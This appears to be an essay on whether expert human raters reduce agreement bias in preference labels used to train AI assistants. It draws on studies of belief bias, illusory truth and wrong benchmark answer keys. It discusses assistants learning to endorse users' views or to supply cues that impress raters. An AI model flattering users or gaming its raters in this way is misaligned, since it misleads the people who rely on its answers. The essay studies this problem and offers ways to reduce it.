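The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%. The experts also had difficulty with endorsement. Their kappa was 0.40 for endorsing, compared with 0.80 for soothing, and the table covers only the cases on which they agreed.

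A rater can like a reply more because it takes the user's side without noticing that it does, or notice and not care. Lay people also rated how helpful the replies were from 0 to 4. The friend's replies averaged 2.87, the therapist's 2.78 and the plain version's 2.73, and the differences were not significant. Since the friend endorsed more than the therapist and reframed less, this might suggest that lay people don't reward agreement.

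That conclusion is unsafe because, across the full set of replies, the friend endorsed the user's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Even if an endorsement added a whole point to a reply's rating, the friend's average would rise by only 0.13 relative to the therapist's. The estimated difference in helpfulness was 0.10, with a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.27, so the result is compatible with a large reward for agreement and with none. The replies that people rated included more endorsements than the full set, so the gap between the roles may have been wider there, but probably not by enough to show whether raters rewarded agreement.

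The experts did not rate helpfulness, so the study can't show whether expert training changes how much people reward agreement. Endorsing the woman's accusation is also not always a fault, since her sister may have meant to punish her. A better test would have experts and lay people choose between the same two replies, one that accepts the accusation and one that leaves the sister's motives open. They would compare the replies under two versions of the woman's message, one that makes the accusation and one that only describes the missed dinner.

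### Who counts as an expert

All these comparisons depend on putting the right people in the expert group. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows how easy it is to choose the wrong ones. In the study, 73 participants each read 48 Reddit comments and judged whether "they" referred to several people, to nobody in particular, or to one specific person. Participants could open the original discussion for context.

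| Group | How Hartmann identified expertise | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers with declared skills in English language | Their own profile | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | None required | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students | High marks in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the people who claimed no expertise. All the crowdworkers were native speakers of English and the students were not, so fluency doesn't explain the students' higher score. But with only seven students, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have given them practice with this pronoun.

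Hartmann's explanation is that the profile option didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. A person might tick "English language" because she writes well. A study that finds no effect of self-declared expertise may therefore miss a real effect of training. Suppose that people with training are right 81% of the time and everyone else 69%. If half of those who claim expertise have the training, and a tenth of the others do, the groups will average 75.0% and 70.2%, so a real advantage of 12 points will look like about 5. If claiming expertise is unrelated to having training, the results won't show the advantage at all.

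The same dilution would affect comparisons of agreement bias. If self-declared experts and other raters showed equal bias, a researcher could not tell whether expertise made no difference or the expert group contained few actual experts.

Professional titles are a firmer basis, but they can be too broad. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect from matching physicians to cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and many had graded a mixture. They note that such a rough measure could have missed a real effect.

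Testing people on the task itself is a more reliable way to find accurate raters than using their profiles. Hartmann took the self-declared experts and the students, removed those who did worse than chance on comments that required context, and kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people, 18 of them crowdworkers, averaged 78.5%, close to the students' score. That figure is somewhat inflated because Hartmann used the same comments to select people and to report their accuracy. Testing them on a second set of comments would show how much of their score was luck.

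Such a test is reliable only if its answer key is sound. One rule in Hartmann's instructions counted "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but another suggested that statements using these words were generic. Many participants followed the second rule and were marked wrong. Accepting their answers on the three affected comments would raise the selected group's average to 79.7%.

Vague instructions can also make knowledgeable people look unreliable in other fields. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students in political science, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models classified texts from 14 published studies. Most of the models agreed with the doctoral students more than the crowdworkers did. But the texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models. When the researchers clarified a vague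 set of coding rules, the students agreed with one another more. Before replacing lay raters with experts, a developer could first check whether the lay raters understood what they were supposed to reward.

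## Where expertise leaves agreement bias in place

A rater who passes a test on her subject still has opinions about it, and she may hold them more firmly than a lay person would. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) studied whether scientists rate evidence more highly when it supports what they already think.

### Scientists and telepathy

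*Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning* describes work by Koehler, who first studied graduate students in science. The students gave better ratings to research reports whose conclusions they agreed with, and the effect was larger among those with stronger beliefs.

Koehler then studied working scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler mailed questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about 74 of the parapsychologists and about 39 of the sceptics replied. Each respondent judged a made-up report of a telepathy experiment, in which a "sender" tries to transmit an image to a "receiver" somewhere else. The reports described either careful or sloppy methods, and the results either supported telepathy or did not.

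Both the sceptics and the parapsychologists gave higher ratings to experiments whose results matched their beliefs. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). But in their written comments, the sceptics criticised the careful experiment less than the sloppy one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. An expert's comments may therefore contain information about quality that her score does not.

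Other studies have also found agreement bias among researchers. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), 75 journal reviewers assessed manuscripts with identical methods but different results. They were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views, and they agreed poorly with one another. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) reports further evidence of confirmation bias among psychologists.

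Koehler's study had no lay group, so it can't show whether scientists are more or less biased than other people. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023), a conference poster, compared scientists with undergraduates. Both groups could recognise weak results from correlational studies, but only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, could recognise weak results from experiments. Prior beliefs still influenced both groups' evaluations of hypothetical findings, particularly those of the scientists.

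*How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* surveyed researchers, including biologists, and found that inexperienced researchers relied more on strong prior beliefs, while the most experienced biologists relied on them less. But researchers at every level tended to say that an ambiguous graph showed a strong result if it came with a small p-value, which measures how unusual the data would be if there were no effect. A p-value alone is a poor guide to the size of an effect, so these researchers were using it much as lay raters use a confident tone. An assistant trained on experts' labels might learn to supply the cues that impress experts.

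One explanation for belief-matching, which Edwards and Smith (1996) examined, is that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and look for faults in the rest. Expertise could make this worse, because most long answers contain something to object to and an expert is more likely to find it. If she looks for faults only in the answer she disagrees with, she may reject it for a real but minor fault and miss a serious error in the other.

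### When a surprising result deserves doubt

Belief-matching is sometimes reasonable. If a man's bathroom scale reads ten kilograms lower than it did the day before, he should suspect that the scale is wrong. A scientist can likewise doubt a study that contradicts a well-supported theory.

Suppose a reader thinks that a study has a 70% chance of being sound before she sees its result. A sound study gets the right answer 95% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. Bayes' rule then gives the following results:

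| Her confidence in a claim | Chance the study is sound if it supports the claim | Chance the study is sound if it contradicts the claim | Her confidence after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 19% |
| 70% | 76% | 60% | 35% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 67% |

A reader who is 90% sure of a claim should think a study that supports it is twice as likely to be sound as one that contradicts it, even if their methods look identical. This gap grows with the reader's confidence, as it did among Koehler's graduate students. Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model judge newspapers in the same way.

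Koehler considered this defence and concluded that the scientists' pattern of ratings might be justifiable. In both studies, agreement affected general verdicts, such as overall quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. A surprising result is a reason to suspect an unreported fault, but a poor reason to change one's opinion of a fully described procedure.

The defence also doesn't allow the reader to ignore the study. In the last row, her confidence should fall from 90% to 67%. She will end up 81% confident if she counts her surprise twice, by marking the study down to 40% because of its result and then applying Bayes' rule again as if the 40% came from the methods section. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, found that 1,096 psychologists changed their minds considerably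 after seeing replications of earlier studies, but less than the evidence warranted. Either double counting or ordinary caution would produce that pattern.

To tell bias from reasonable doubt, researchers need to know what each person believed beforehand, how reliable they thought such studies were, and what they wanted to be true. *Of preferences and priors* comes close to this. Across four studies with 4,010 participants, some people judged the quality of politically relevant research before they knew whether its results suited their side, and others judged it afterwards. The two groups' ratings could differ for sound Bayesian reasons, so the researchers also modelled the influence of beliefs and preferences separately, and found that each had its own effect. Wanting a result to be true is not evidence for it, so the effect of preferences is hard to defend. The participants were political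 partisans, though, and the same test on experts in their own field would be more informative here.

Whether the rater reasoned well matters less for preference labels, because the reward model receives only the label. A reasonable expert with a false belief will still label the pair wrongly.

### Judges who ignored the politics of a case

The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each problem came in versions that differed in a politically charged but legally irrelevant detail.

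In one problem, participants decided whether an officer had broken a law on disclosure by alerting a family-counselling centre. Some read that the centre was pro-choice and others that it was anti-abortion. When the centre was pro-choice, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians found a violation. When it was anti-abortion, the two groups diverged, and the share among egalitarian individualists rose to 60%. Kahan and colleagues describe these divisions among the public as modest, and those in the study's other problem were larger.

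The judges' and lawyers' decisions did not vary with their values in this way. Law students were only slightly less biased than the public. Training may not have its full effect until people have practised for some time, or the people who stay in the profession may have been less biased to begin with. Either way, a developer who recruits law students as experts can't assume they will resist bias as well as judges do.

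The judges were, however, as divided along cultural lines as the public on climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from bias only when they are reasoning about law. Judges spend years deciding which facts matter in a case, often with opposing lawyers and a higher court ready to object, but they don't learn from this which facts matter in an argument about the climate.

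The result need not conflict with Koehler's, because the two studies tested different kinds of belief. A judge knows that a centre's position on abortion should not affect how she reads a disclosure law, whereas a scientist considers her theory directly relevant to whether a surprising experiment went wrong. Professional training may teach people to set aside what their field treats as irrelevant while making them more confident in what it teaches as fact. If so, experts will be most prone to agreement bias when their own field has taught them the error.

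This would also affect how experts respond to users. A doctor may have much more practice in contradicting patients who have diagnosed themselves from the internet than in doubting a colleague who repeats advice they both learned at medical school. Researchers could test this by attributing the same false claim to a patient in one version of a prompt and to a physician in another.

### Knowing a fact and forgetting to use it

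Raters may also fail to use what they know. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, showed people statements twice, including some that contradicted facts they knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer.

The researchers compared two explanations. In one, a person first searches her memory and relies on how easy the statement feels only if she finds nothing. In the other, she goes by ease first and searches her memory only if the statement doesn't feel easy. Let K be the chance that she retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that ease leads her to answer "true", and G the chance that she answers "true" when guessing. She will call a false statement true with probability

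Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose a rater has a 0.9 chance of knowing the answer (K) and a 0.5 chance of guessing correctly (G), and repetition raises the chance of relying on ease (F) from 0.1 to 0.2. If the rater uses knowledge first, the error rate hardly changes, rising from 5.5% to 6%. If the rater relies on ease first, it rises from 14.5% to 24%, so even an expert who knows the answer would be quite vulnerable.

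Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the model in which ease comes first, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this, pointing out that their knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine. With a corrected version, neither explanation was clearly better across seven existing datasets. The paper's own experiments favoured the knowledge-first explanation. In one, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods, and repetition raised belief by 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17 standard deviations respectively.

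Knowledge therefore seems to weaken the effect of repetition without removing it. In the other experiment, 126 students saw a short hint before each statement. A relevant hint, such as a reminder that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't, made them much better at telling true statements from false ones but didn't reduce the effect of repetition.

A developer could give expert raters a similar reminder by showing them a relevant reference before each pair. This should improve their labels even if they already know the material, because they would be more likely to recall the right fact while rating. However, participants in the experiments judged whether single statements were true. A rater who sees a correction next to the error already has a partial reminder, so the reference may help less.

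### When the answer key is wrong

We can no longer safely assume, as we have so far, that the experts know at least as much as whoever wrote the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, with answers that are easy to verify and hard to guess. The problems range from fluid flow to black holes, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with tools and web access, solved 49 of them.

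At first the model seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the researchers checked with the specialists who had supplied those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the specialists corrected these errors, all the model's answers to those problems proved right.

These specialists were about as expert as raters can be, and each had chosen a problem from their own area. They were still wrong on several problems, and they found out only because someone asked them to look again. If their original verdicts had been preference labels, a reward model trained on them would have learned to prefer the wrong answers. Few labelling budgets would cover another day of a specialist's time on a pair she thinks she has already judged.

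Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They audited physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts, the model was marked wrong on every attempt for 98 of 202 text-only questions. The auditors attributed 86 of these failures to a wrong reference answer or a faulty question, four to the grading software and eight to the model.

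The 86 include ambiguous questions, so the model was not necessarily right on all of them. The auditors, who were doctoral students in physics, also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two auditors working on the same question disagreed 29% of the time, in which case a third decided. But these problems would have to be very large to reverse a result of 86 to eight.

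Both audits reopened questions because the model and the answer key disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that the two shared. Such mistakes are plausible because the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, as Chandra and colleagues found. On one question in Ansari and colleagues' study, the model repeatedly copied a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity. If a published formula is wrong, an expert and a model may both use it and agree on the wrong answer.

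### How a good expert's q falls below one half

An expert can answer most problems correctly and still usually be wrong when she disagrees with a more accurate model. Suppose she solves 90% of a set of problems correctly, the model solves 98%, and their errors are independent. She is right and the model is wrong on 1.8% of the problems (0.9 × 0.02), while the model is right and she is wrong on 9.8% (0.1 × 0.98). On the problems that exactly one of them gets right, her prior answer is therefore correct about 16% of the time (1.8/11.6).

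In general, if the expert solves a share a of the problems and the model solves a share b, her prior accuracy on these disputed problems is

q = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

This is below one half whenever b is greater than a. The next table keeps the expert at 90% while the model improves. Its last column shows the result of applying the label-accuracy model to a pair with her answer and the model's, using v = 0.2 and m = 0.9.

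| Problems the model solves | Disputed problems, as a share of all | Expert's q on disputed problems | Correct labels on disputed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 80% | 26% | 0.69 | 72% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 95% | 14% | 0.32 | 49% |
| 98% | 12% | 0.16 | 38% |

The expert is equally knowledgeable in every row. Her labels get worse because, as the model improves, there are fewer problems that she can answer correctly and it can't. A developer who tested her on a random sample of problems would measure a q of 0.9 and might never notice the decline in her labels.

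*TheoPhysEval* shows how low q can fall in practice. In the final grading, the model failed one problem. If three of its correct answers had first been marked wrong by mistake, the specialists' original solutions would have been right on only one of the four disputed problems. Some specialists had used AI tools to prepare their solutions and might have made more errors without them.

With q at 0.16, the expert would have to settle about 36% of the disputed pairs by checking before most of her labels on them were correct. A developer can reduce this work by having her check only the problems where she and the model disagree, instead of re-deriving everything. In the example, they disagree on only about one problem in eight, and she can easily find those problems by writing down her own answer first.

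The expert also needs to keep an open mind. On two of the six benchmarks in Ansari and colleagues' study, the auditors had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. This stops the reference from shaping an expert's first thoughts, but it doesn't make her less attached to those thoughts. To address that attachment, a developer could give the disputed pair to a second expert without saying which answer came from the first.

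Expertise can reduce agreement bias in physics because the specialist can redo the calculation. If a model gives better advice than a doctor on how a patient should eat over the next 30 years, rechecking the advice or consulting a second doctor may not show that it is better. Belief-matching would then penalise the model for using accurate information that the doctor lacks.

### Slips, shared errors and divided fields

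An expert's false belief may be hers alone, common to her whole field, or one side of a live dispute. Ansari and colleagues' audit contains a clear case of an individual error. The answer to one question was a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, neither of which can be negative. The answer key gave −√2 because its author had made an arithmetic mistake in the last step. The correct answer is 2 − √2, and almost any other physicist who checked the working would have found it.

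Another question was about a mass on a spring with friction. Physics students learn that an amount of friction called critical damping brings the mass to rest fastest without overshooting, but it is easy to forget the condition "without overshooting". The question was whether a mass with less friction could ever return to its equilibrium position sooner, and the answer key incorrectly gave "no". If someone pulls both masses aside and lets go, the one with less friction passes through that position after a finite time, while the critically damped one approaches it without reaching it. The auditor saw the mistake, so not every physicist makes it, but many people could have learned the rule without that condition.

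Experts may also disagree because the evidence is inconclusive or the question is ambiguous. Koehler's parapsychologists and sceptics disagreed about whether telepathy exists. By contrast, one physics question in the audit didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Experts who chose different conventions would have marked each other wrong even if they agreed about the physics. Rewriting the question is enough to settle that kind of dispute.

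These errors look very different to a developer who collects five labels for each pair. Suppose experts always label by belief and the average expert is wrong 10% of the time. In the middle row below, every expert is wrong on the same tenth of questions. In the last row, experts divide evenly on a fifth of the questions and agree on the right answer to the rest.

| Source of the errors | Majority of five is wrong | Wrong majorities that are unanimous |
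|---|---|---|
| Individual slips | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Errors shared by the whole field | 10% | 100% |
| A field divided into two camps | 10% | 6% |

Extra labels nearly eliminate individual raters' slips. They don't reduce errors in a field where experts disagree, but the split votes at least show which items are disputed. When raters share an error, they all vote the same way, so the votes don't reveal it.

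Shared errors can also make an assistant worse at questions it already answers correctly. Suppose an assistant gives the right answer to a question 98% of the time, but everyone in the field believes the wrong one. With v at 0.2 and m at 0.9, the right answer gets only 28% of the labels. The assistant would then give the right answer only 30% of the time after the idealised training of Shapira and colleagues with β at 5. To prevent this, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the field's common beliefs, such as a calculation, an experiment or a proof checker.

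When a field is divided, the labels depend on whom the developer hires. If 70% of the experts belong to one camp and each expert picks her own camp's answer 90% of the time, that camp's answer gets 66% of the labels. An assistant that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the larger camp's answer 96% of the time after the same training, so users would rarely see the view that 30% of the experts hold. Offering raters an answer that explains the dispute might help, but only if the developer instructs them to prefer it to one that simply takes their side.
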